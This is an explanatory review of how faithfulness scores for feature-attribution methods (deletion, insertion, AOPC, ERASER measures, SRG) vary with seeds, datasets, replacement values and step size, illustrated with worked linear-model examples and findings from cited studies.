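# How faithfulness scores for feature attributions depend on seeds, datasets and evaluation settings

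## How a faithfulness score is computed and where its variation comes from

A feature attribution gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "husky", every pixel gets a number, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap. If the model reads text, every token (a word or a piece of one) gets a number. There are many procedures for producing these numbers, called attribution methods, and they often give different results for the same model and photograph. People can't tell which method is right just by looking at the heatmaps, because a model that has learned to recognise huskies by the snow behind them should get a heatmap that highlights the snow. Researchers therefore compare methods by faithfulness scores, which are meant to measure how well an attribution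 reflects what the model relies on.

There is no standard faithfulness score. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Most of the popular tests for attributions remove the features that the attribution ranks highest and measure how the output changes.

### The attribution methods

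Seven methods recur in experiments on this subject. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the first four.

- Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one nudges a feature slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient, with its sign, by the feature's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input (often all black) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
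- LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed.
- Occlusion covers one feature or region at a time and records how far the output falls.
- LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, whose coefficients become the scores.
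- KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to altered copies, but weights them so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values: the average change in output when a feature joins the others, over every order in which they could join.

Some attribution methods are closely related. For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient for feature $i$, which saliency uses, is the weight $w_i$ whatever the input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero reference and occlusion with zeros all rank the features by $w_i x_i$ instead. With weights 2 and 1 and inputs 1 and 5, saliency ranks the first feature higher (2 against 1) and the other three methods rank the second higher (5 against 2), though all four are computed correctly.

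### The deletion test, step by step

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the deletion test its usual form. The evaluator computes an attribution for one image, sorts the pixels from highest to lowest, and removes them in that order, one group at a time. The number of pixels in each group is the step size. Because the network needs a full image as input, "removing" a pixel means overwriting it with a replacement value, such as black, the average colour, a blur or noise. After each removal, the evaluator runs the altered image through the model and records the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, continuing until every pixel has been replaced. The score for the image is the average of these probabilities, and the score for the method is the average over many images.

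Suppose the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 on the intact photograph, 0.5 after a third of the pixels are removed, 0.2 after two thirds and 0.1 after all of them. The average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.425. A second attribution for the same photograph might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.6. The first attribution scores better because a lower average is better: removing the pixels the model relies on should make the probability fall early. Both curves start and end at the same values because every ranking starts with the same intact image and, with a fixed replacement value, ends with the same empty one. Two methods' scores can therefore differ only because of the probabilities in between.

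### Insertion, removal order, and the measures for text

Insertion begins with an emptied image and adds the highest-ranked features first. The output should rise early, so a higher average is better. The two tests can disagree because the early readings of a deletion test come from images close to the original, while those of an insertion test come from images far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper attribution maps tend to do well on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

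Another vocabulary describes removal by its order. MoRF means most relevant first, as in deletion; LeRF means least relevant first, where a good attribution should leave the output almost untouched for a long time. The score that usually goes with these is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the version that Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, set out, it is

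$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. For the husky the drops are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and their sum divided by four is 0.475. That is 0.9 minus 0.425, the deletion score turned upside down. Under MoRF a higher AOPC is better, under LeRF a lower one.

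*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, defines two measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted tokens are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted tokens remain, and lower is better. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a full review, 0.4 without the highlighted tokens and 0.8 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1. When a method gives tokens graded scores, the benchmark averages each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

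The two measures can disagree. On the benchmark's movie reviews, LIME came first on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores. Gradients beat the model's own attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but did worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.112 against 0.097). DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question, and it remains one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such measures can penalise a method unfairly when its scores cause more or less information to be lost during removal.

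Faithfulness correlation dispenses with the ranked order. Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura proposed it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). The evaluator draws random subsets $S$ of a fixed size, replaces the features in each, and computes the Pearson correlation between the drop in output and the summed attributions $\phi_i$ of the features that went:

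$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big).$$

Gradient times input scores a perfect 1 on a linear model when removed features are replaced with zeros, because its attributions add up to exactly the drop in output that the removal causes. A related score is computed by removing features one at a time and correlating each feature's attribution with the resulting drop. All these scores are called faithfulness, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, describes the definitions as "inequivalent".

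### Four sources of variation

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, write any such score as a function,

$$F(f, x, e, a, b, c) = s,$$

with a model $f$, an input $x$, an attribution $e$ and a set of choices $a$, $b$, $c$ that the evaluator must make before computing anything. These choices are the evaluation settings, and there may be more or fewer than three. Writing the score this way makes it plain that "the faithfulness of LRP" is an incomplete expression, rather like the fuel consumption of a car with no mention of speed or road. It also shows where variation can enter.

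A faithfulness score depends on the trained model in two ways, because the attribution is computed from the model and the test runs altered inputs through it. Retraining the same architecture with a different training seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, may change both the attribution and the model's outputs on altered inputs, even though accuracy stays the same. Researchers call this underspecification. ROAR, short for remove and retrain, requires further training runs because it deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and measures how much accuracy a newly trained model loses.

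The choice of evaluation inputs matters because a method's score is an average over images or texts that may differ a great deal. Tomsett and colleagues scored all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow, but the scores of individual images varied widely. Wickstrøm and colleagues, who had limited computing time, used 1,000 images of handwritten digits but only 100 from ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.

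Scores also vary with the evaluator's settings, which include the replacement value, the step size, the order of removal, whether to rescale the attributions beforehand, and how to turn a curve into one number. The stopping point varies too. Most studies remove every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions others that stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Wickstrøm and colleagues combined three step sizes, three kinds of replacement, and rescaling on or off, all common in the literature, which gave eighteen versions of a single test for each dataset. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement because earlier studies had found deletion and insertion sensitive to such choices.

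The remaining source of variation is random sampling, which can occur in the attribution method or in the metric. LIME and KernelSHAP sample altered inputs. So does RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their tests. It averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image, so a second run with other masks gives a slightly different map. In the metric, replacement values are random if they are noise, and faithfulness correlation depends on which subsets of features the evaluator draws. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an attribution method, computed faithfulness correlation with 100 runs and subsets of six features. A 28-by-28-pixel image has roughly 300 trillion subsets of that size, so an estimate from 100 of them has sampling error.

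These sources of variation call for different remedies. Error from random draws shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of draws, as does error from sampling images from one population. Averaging can't determine which settings to use, such as whether to blur or add noise. The sources also interact. Tomsett and colleagues describe the model, the attribution method and the metric as so tightly coupled that it is very hard to say which of them caused an inconsistency.

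### Shifts and rank reversals

Variation in a score matters only if it changes the conclusion, which is nearly always that one method is more faithful than another. A change of setting that moves every method's score together leaves that comparison intact. For the husky, the first attribution's curve scores 0.425 as a plain average, 0.4 as an area by the trapezoid rule, and 0.8 by the formula of Picard and colleagues, which sums the readings after the first. The second attribution's curve scores 0.6, about 0.63 and 1.5. The first attribution has the lower, and so better, score under all three conventions because each convention gives the middle readings equal weight and the two curves start and end at the same values.

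A rank reversal occurs when the better-scoring of two methods becomes the worse-scoring one. Wickstrøm and colleagues show both cases on MNIST handwritten digits, using deletion-style scores where lower is better.

| Method | Noise as replacement | Blur as replacement | Settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 | 12.07 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 | 9.72 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | 11.53 |

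Every score falls by about half between the first and last columns, but the ranking stays the same. A larger step size would have this effect because it leaves fewer readings to add up, though this explanation is an inference from the numbers. The scores change much less from noise to blur, but LRP moves from last to first because blur improved its score and worsened the other two. A change in settings therefore matters when it affects methods differently, and the size of the change in scores is a poor guide to whether it does.

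Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Spearman's coefficient, the usual one, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

for $n$ methods without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. Under noise the order is saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP; under blur it is LRP, saliency, KernelSHAP. The differences in rank are 1, 1 and 2, their squares sum to 6, and $\rho$ is −0.5.

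With three methods, the coefficient $\rho$ can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so a single value gives little information. With many methods, it can hide the change readers care about most, a new top-ranked method. If the first two of ten methods swap places and the rest keep theirs, $\rho$ is still 0.99. Some studies also use $\rho$ to compare orderings of images, correlating one method's per-image scores under two settings. This does not measure whether the methods keep their order.

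### Why no ground truth picks the settings

People cannot label correct attributions the way they label photographs for a classifier. If they could, they could resolve most of these difficulties by choosing the settings that give the right answer on labelled cases. The correct attribution depends on how the model reached its output, which is what the attribution is supposed to reveal. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that when a heatmap looks strange, a person cannot tell whether the method has failed or the model itself behaves strangely. Comparing attributions with outlines that people draw around the object does not help. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car partly by the road, where a correct attribution would be marked down for including the road.

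Tomsett and colleagues tried building models whose workings were known in advance, using images generated by rules like those in tests of human visual reasoning. This approach limited them to very simple models, and the results did not reflect what they saw with more complex ones.

Even when a model is fully known, which feature matters more depends on the comparison being made. In a linear model with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 1 and 5, a small change to the first feature affects the output more than an equal change to the second, but setting the second feature to zero affects it more than setting the first to zero. If features are instead replaced with typical values, and 5 is typical of the second feature, replacing that feature changes nothing. The settings of a faithfulness test determine which comparison it makes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) accordingly treats the replacement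 value as a parameter of the metric.

Without true attributions to compare against, researchers cannot check a score's validity (whether it measures faithfulness at all), but they can check its reliability (whether its results are consistent). Tomsett and colleagues and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) both borrow this distinction from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. A score that reverses its ranking under an equally defensible setting therefore lacks the reliability that validity requires, though even a perfectly stable score may measure the wrong thing. In practice, according to Wickstrøm and colleagues, evaluators mostly take their settings from earlier studies, which use different settings from one another.

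## The value that replaces removed features

A rank reversal can occur even in a model with two features. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and take the input $x = (6, 1)$, where the output is 9. Gradient times input scores the features 6 and 3, so a deletion test of that attribution removes $x_1$ first. Saliency scores them 1 and 3, so its test removes $x_2$ first. Two common replacement values are zero and the feature's average in the training data. Suppose the averages are 5 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

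| Replacement value | Attribution method | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient times input | 9, 3, 0 | 4.0 |
| Zero | Saliency | 9, 6, 0 | 5.0 |
| Training means | Gradient times input | 9, 8, 2 | 6.33 |
| Training means | Saliency | 9, 3, 2 | 4.67 |

Gradient times input scores higher when zeros replace the removed features, and saliency scores higher when training means do. In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the best deletion order sorts the features by that drop. With zeros, the drops are 6 and 3. With training means, they are 1 and 6, because $x_1 = 6$ is close to its mean while $x_2 = 1$ is well above its mean. The best order therefore depends on the replacement value, and an attribution method scores well when it ranks the features in nearly that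 order. On a linear model, integrated gradients with reference input $r$ gives exactly $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so using the same $r$ in the test guarantees it the best possible score.

### Rankings on a trained network

Picard and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real image classifier. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images. They then repeated the computation with other replacement values, 11 in all. Four are constants: zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour and a randomly chosen colour. Two are noise, uniform or normal. Three fill the region with the image's own average colour or with its own pixels, shuffled locally or across the whole image. The last two scramble the magnitudes or the phases of the image's Fourier transform, which describes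 it as a sum of waves.

The ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the replacement value. Picard and colleagues compared nine values on 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens, and found Deletion just as unstable there. They give no confidence intervals, so some of the swaps between closely matched methods may be sampling noise.

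### Two propositions about linear models

Picard and colleagues also prove two propositions about linear models, to show that the instability does not come from the complexity of deep networks. The first concerns replacement with zeros. It states that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all minimise the deletion score. The proof rests on counting. A feature that goes first is missing from all $d$ later readings, the next one from $d-1$ of them, and so on, so the readings add up to

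$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th feature removed. The total is smallest when the largest multipliers meet the largest products $w x$, which means removing features in descending order of $w_i x_i$. The printed proof omits the minus sign but reaches the right conclusion.

In the second proposition the evaluator adds noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each removed feature. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency (here the gradient with its sign) minimises the deletion score, along with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and equals it on a linear model. This time the sign matters. The noise averages one half, so it raises the feature, and the expected total is

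$$d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}.$$

The sum now has a plus sign, so removing the smallest weight first gives the smallest total. The saliency order gives the largest total, which is the worst possible score. In the two-feature model, the expected readings are 9, 10.5 and 11 for the saliency order (mean 10.17) and 9, 9.5 and 11 for the opposite order (mean 9.83). The proposition would hold for noise that lowers features on average, such as noise between −1 and 0. With noise that averages zero, every order has the same expected score.

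Despite the mistake, deletion still depends on the replacement value, since the best order differs between the two cases. But the mistake removes the theoretical support for the claim that noise favours saliency. The proposition also does not quite match the experiment, because the list of 11 values describes uniform noise as filling the region rather than being added to it. Filling with noise sets the feature to one half on average, and the best order then follows $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$.

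### Inputs the model has never seen

A partly blacked-out photograph is also out of distribution for a deep network, meaning that it is unlike the training data. The network's output may therefore fall for reasons that have little to do with what the black patches cover.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or random ones. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of its changed predictions were unrelated to the original class. With half of every image blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, so the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of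 black squares.

The replacement value can make a faithfulness test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the regions ranked highest by four sets of scores and counted how often the prediction changed. Three sets were LIME explanations of different networks: the network under test, the same architecture trained from another seed, and a different architecture. The fourth set was random. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at roughly the same rate. On a small vision transformer, which can leave out the removed patches instead of replacing them, the network's own explanation did best and the random scores changed few predictions.

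Other colours cause similar problems. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the most common replacement for natural images is the dataset's mean colour, usually a grey, but grey pixels can still contribute to a model's decision. Picard and colleagues tested ResNet50 on images that contained only the replacement. For most of the eight replacements they tried, the network predicted a class with high confidence. They also note, following earlier work, that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on its random initialisation.

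When the output falls during a deletion test, part of the fall comes from losing the feature and part from the strangeness of the altered image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tried to separate the two by including random removal in the comparison, with both zeros and noise as replacements. The effect of the strangeness probably doesn't cancel out between attributions, because their maps have different shapes. Removing scattered pixels leaves a speckled image, while removing a compact region leaves a hole, and one may disrupt the network much more than the other.

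### Why insertion rankings look stable

The replacement value should affect insertion scores too. In a linear model, each insertion reading equals $f(x) + f(r)$ minus the matching deletion reading. In the two-feature example, gradient times input scores 5.0 on insertion and saliency 4.0 with zeros, but with training means they score 4.67 and 6.33. Higher is better, so the ranking reverses, as it did for deletion. However, when Picard and colleagues compared 11 replacement values on 14,000 explanations for ResNet50, they found that insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings.

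Picard and colleagues explain this by looking at which altered images contribute most to each score. They gave each altered image an out-of-distribution score based on its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images they classed as out of distribution. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the data, because most of the area under a deletion curve accumulates before the output collapses, while the photograph is still largely intact. According to Picard and colleagues, the methods that score best on insertion are those that restore the image to something the network recognises in the fewest steps, more or less regardless of the filler.

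That interpretation is plausible but untested, because they measured the stability and the out-of-distribution share but did not test whether one causes the other. On the vision transformer, insertion rankings depended noticeably more on the replacement value, which they attributed to the model's architecture and training.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that out-of-distribution inputs make the insertion test less reliable. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. They therefore knew which pixels mattered, and could rank attribution methods by how well each recovered those pixels. One version of the network is unaffected by colours outside its list. The other has extra channels that respond to unlisted colours and feed into the counting through random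 connections, which imitates a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. For each test, they computed the rank correlation between its ordering of the methods and the true ordering. One of the tests, Sensitivity-N, is closely related to faithfulness correlation.

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
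| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion fared worst, with its ranking almost unrelated to the ground truth once the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built colour counter is very different from ResNet50, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over. The result still counts against choosing insertion over deletion for its more stable rankings.

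In the same experiment, the accuracy of integrated gradients depended on its reference input. The images had a dark grey background, with a value of 20 in each colour channel. The method passed the accuracy threshold set by Zhang and colleagues when the reference was that grey and failed when it was pure black, although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. They could find the right reference only because they had designed the network.

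### Removing information without leaving the distribution

Picard and colleagues say a replacement value should remove the information in the region and keep the altered image close to the model's training distribution. They measure the first by how far the model's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) fall as the replacement covers more of the image, and the second by the same nearest-neighbour distance as before. None of the 11 values did well on both. Values that removed information more efficiently pushed the image further out of distribution.

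Their remedy is to compute a replacement image for each model. People choose black or grey because those colours look empty to them, but what is empty for a network depends on its training. So Picard and colleagues search for an image that produces no activity in the network's penultimate layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

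Here $f_\ell$ gives the activations of that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a Fourier description back into an image. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. The magnitudes $r$ stay fixed at the dataset average, which keeps the image's broad texture natural. If the search succeeds completely, the final layer's input is all zeros and the class scores equal that layer's constant terms. The evaluator then covers removed regions with pieces of this image. The images found for nine ImageNet models looked very different from one another.

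On ResNet50, this replacement gave a better trade-off than the fixed values, removing more information for a given distance from the data. Part of this advantage comes from how the search works. It drives activations towards zero, which by itself brings the logits down to their constants and, as Picard and colleagues observe, limits the distance to the nearest training image. The better trade-off does not show that the replacement ranks attribution methods more correctly, and Picard and colleagues do not test this with known attributions.

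The search may also fail to find the best image, as Picard and colleagues concede. The objective applies to the complete replacement image, but a deletion test covers parts of a photograph with fragments of that image, and the formula doesn't control how the network responds to the mixture. Because each model gets its own image, comparing faithfulness scores between two models changes the replacement value as well as the model.

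### Letting a generative model fill the gap

An image generator can fill the removed region so that the result still looks like a photograph. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared a diffusion model with four simpler replacements: the dataset's mean colour, a colour sampled from the image, patches from random training images, and a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. They removed patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the removal steps. The diffusion model kept this average highest. Its effect was also surprisingly close to that of dropping patches from a vision transformer, although the two methods work quite differently. Patches from random training images did badly because they don't match the rest of the image, even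 though each looks natural on its own.

The choice of replacement changed this average more than any other setting did. Blücher and colleagues reported a variation of 0.188 for the replacement, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

Some researchers treat a high average probability as a sign of reliability, since the model can still use what remains of the original. By Picard and colleagues' criteria, it may be a bad sign, because the probability also stays high if the information was never removed. Their example is a husky classifier that relies on snow. If the attribution is correct, the deletion test removes the snowy region first, and the generator uses the surroundings to fill it with snow again. The probability barely changes, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. When the test reaches the dog, the generator fills that gap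 with snow too, which adds to the evidence for "husky". In another example, a diffusion model reconstructed images with the same content from an attribution of random pixels and from a more structured one, which would give both attributions the same deletion score.

The objection applies to any replacement inferred from the rest of the input. If $x_2$ always equalled $x_1 - 5$ in some dataset, a perfect filler given $x_1 = 6$ would restore $x_2 = 1$, and the output would stay at 9 even though $x_2$ has the largest weight in the model. Picard and colleagues accept that generated replacements are reasonable when the model does not rely on the background, but an evaluator would have to know beforehand whether it does.

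*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) describes a test that uses the classifier's second choice of class for the image. The test covers between 10 and 50 per cent of the image, starting with the patches the attribution ranks highest. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then fills the covered area using the name of the second class as its prompt. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class, and not if it switches to another, such as "jigsaw puzzle".

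This changed which method ranked first. On three convolutional networks, tests that deleted, blurred or averaged the removed pixels all ranked SmoothGrad first. The new test favoured Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, or FullGrad, which combines gradient contributions from all layers. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because its maps are scattered, so removing the pixels they highlight leaves a speckled image that confuses a convolutional network whatever those pixels contained. As evidence, they show images where the prediction changes when SmoothGrad's pixels are removed as in the older tests, but not when they are replaced with generated content.

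They also measured how far each test separated real attribution methods from random scores, after rescaling all the tests to the same range. Their generator-based test scored 0.49 on ResNet-50, 0.55 on VGG and 0.69 on a cat-and-dog version of AlexNet, while the best alternatives scored 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32. On a vision transformer, blurring and mean colours did about as well as the generator. A test should at least separate real methods from random scores, but doing so doesn't show that it ranks the real methods correctly.

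Asking for another class makes the generator less likely to paint the snow back, but then it is unclear whether the prediction changed because the evidence for the old class has gone or because the picture now contains evidence for a new one. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 per cent because Stable Diffusion often adds another object beyond that point. They also run the attribution method again on the altered image and weight each success by whether the method highlights the repainted area or areas it had already linked to the second class. Each method is therefore evaluated partly using its own attributions.

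In a user study with 22 participants and 656 responses, people strongly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first. This is good evidence only for plausibility, since participants could not see what the classifier relied on, although Cohen and colleagues take it as support for faithfulness too. The method is slow and works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 means 661 of ImageNet's 1,000.

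### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues offer a cheaper remedy that keeps the simple replacements and changes the score. Their starting point is that the ranking depends on the removal order and the replacement value together. For three methods they found these rankings, best first:

| Replacement | Most relevant first (MoRF) | Least relevant first (LeRF) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
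| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients is first in two of the cells and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues explain this using $R$, the average probability of the original class when features are removed in random order. Under MoRF a good attribution should score below $R$, but by at most $R$, since the score cannot fall below zero. Under LeRF it should score above $R$, by at most $1 - R$. A harsh replacement that destroys the prediction almost at once might have an $R$ of 0.1, which leaves MoRF very little room to tell methods apart. LeRF has the same problem with a gentle replacement, where $R$ is high. Across their experiments, the spread between methods rose with $R$ under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with it under LeRF (−0.92).

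They therefore add the two gains together, in what they call the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (\mathrm{LeRF} - R) + (R - \mathrm{MoRF}) = \mathrm{LeRF} - \mathrm{MoRF}.$$

$R$ cancels in SRG, and a random ranking scores zero whatever the replacement. Blücher and colleagues tested SRG on 100 ImageNet images in 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four numbers of patches and two trained versions of ResNet50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF, 23 under LeRF and 7 under SRG. The remaining disagreements under SRG were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied less across the set-ups under SRG, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for its gain under MoRF and 0.0128 for its gain under LeRF.

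*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) adopted the measure as more reliable than either order alone, and computed it with only one replacement value, each image's mean colour.

Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values on 14,000 explanations, and found SRG rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference to the replacements Blücher and colleagues chose, which they say lacked values that remove information thoroughly. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Twelve methods can change order in far more ways than the handful Blücher and colleagues ranked, and Picard and colleagues define their curves on logits, whereas Blücher and colleagues use probabilities.

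The two-feature model shows that SRG cannot be fully stable across replacement values. Removing the least relevant features first leaves the same inputs as inserting the most relevant ones, so SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score. With zeros as the replacement, gradient times input gets 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0 and saliency gets −1.0. With training means, they get −1.67 and 1.67. The ranking still reverses because SRG cancels the effect a replacement has on all methods alike, but keeps the part that favours one method over another.

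Blücher and colleagues' own results include an example of this. They computed Shapley values, which need their own replacement value, and varied that value separately from the test's. When the test extended surrounding pixels into the gap, Shapley values computed the same way scored 0.07 higher in SRG than those computed with mean colours. When the test used mean colours, the mean-colour version scored 0.04 higher. They point out that even the worse match scored 0.40, above the 0.35 of LRP, the best method that does not remove features. So SRG seems able to establish large differences between methods, but differences of a few hundredths may only reflect which method's replacement value matches the test's.

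### Masking and deleting tokens in text

Unlike a pixel, a word can be deleted without a replacement, because a sentence can be shorter. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence, so the input stays in distribution, but its meaning is reversed. Deleting other words can break the grammar. Masking puts a placeholder where the word was, which preserves the length and marks the gap. Whether the model handles the placeholder well depends on whether it was trained on inputs that contained such placeholders.

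Studies often use one name for these different operations. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from language, calls its test deletion but masks the selected tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, replaces question tokens with the padding token used to fill out short inputs, and alters the image's pixels. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and blocks the model's attention to the selected tokens, because deleting them would shift the positions of the rest and require retokenizing the text. Scores from these tests are not comparable, even when each test is called deletion.

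*ICE* (2026) measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing tokens matters for language models. It compared deletion with retrieval infill, which replaces tokens with others drawn from the same distribution, and set each attribution against random ones. Results from the two methods differed by up to 44 percentage points. Under deletion, 18 of 56 English configurations were "anti-faithful", meaning they scored worse than the random attributions. Infill may leave in some of the signal the test meant to remove, because the new words come from the same kind of text. *ICE* warns that this could make attributions look less faithful than they are. For GPT-2 in Hindi, however, infill gave higher scores than deletion.

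Models that process images or video as tokens also allow removed regions to be either replaced or left out. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models, runs every test twice, once replacing the removed regions with the clip's average and once leaving their tokens out of the sequence. Running both at least shows whether a method's lead depends on this choice.

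## Step size, patch size and other evaluation settings

After choosing a replacement value, the evaluator must also decide how many features to remove between readings, whether to remove single pixels or patches, how much of the input to remove in total, whether to rescale the attributions, and how to turn the readings into one number. Evaluators often follow convention in making these choices. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran their tests on ImageNet photographs in 224 steps because an earlier study had done so, then chose patches of 14 by 14 pixels so that their patch-based test would have a similar number of steps.

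These evaluation settings can reverse the ranking of two attributions even when the model simply adds up its inputs. Suppose four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an output of 10, and removing a feature subtracts its contribution. Under attribution A, the features are removed in the order of contributions 4, 2, 3, 1, and under attribution B, in the order 3, 4, 1, 2.

| Step size | Readings for A | Score for A | Readings for B | Score for B |
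|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 4.20 | 10, 7, 3, 2, 0 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 10, 4, 0 | 4.67 | 10, 3, 0 | 4.33 |

Lower scores are better. When features are removed one at a time, A scores better because it removes the most important feature first. When they are removed in pairs, the order within a pair doesn't matter, and B scores better because its first pair contains the two most important features.

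### Step size

Small steps give a detailed curve but require many runs of the model. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs for each photograph and attribution method, while removing 224 at a time takes 224 runs. For 12 methods and 1,000 photographs, that is about 602 million runs compared with 2.7 million.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also warn that removing one or a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects. An adversarial change is one that a person would hardly notice, sometimes to a single pixel, that flips a network's prediction. A map that highlights such a pixel may get a good deletion score even if it misses most of what the network normally uses to recognise a husky. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite the adversarial behaviour of networks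 as a reason to treat insertion as the main score and deletion as a secondary one.

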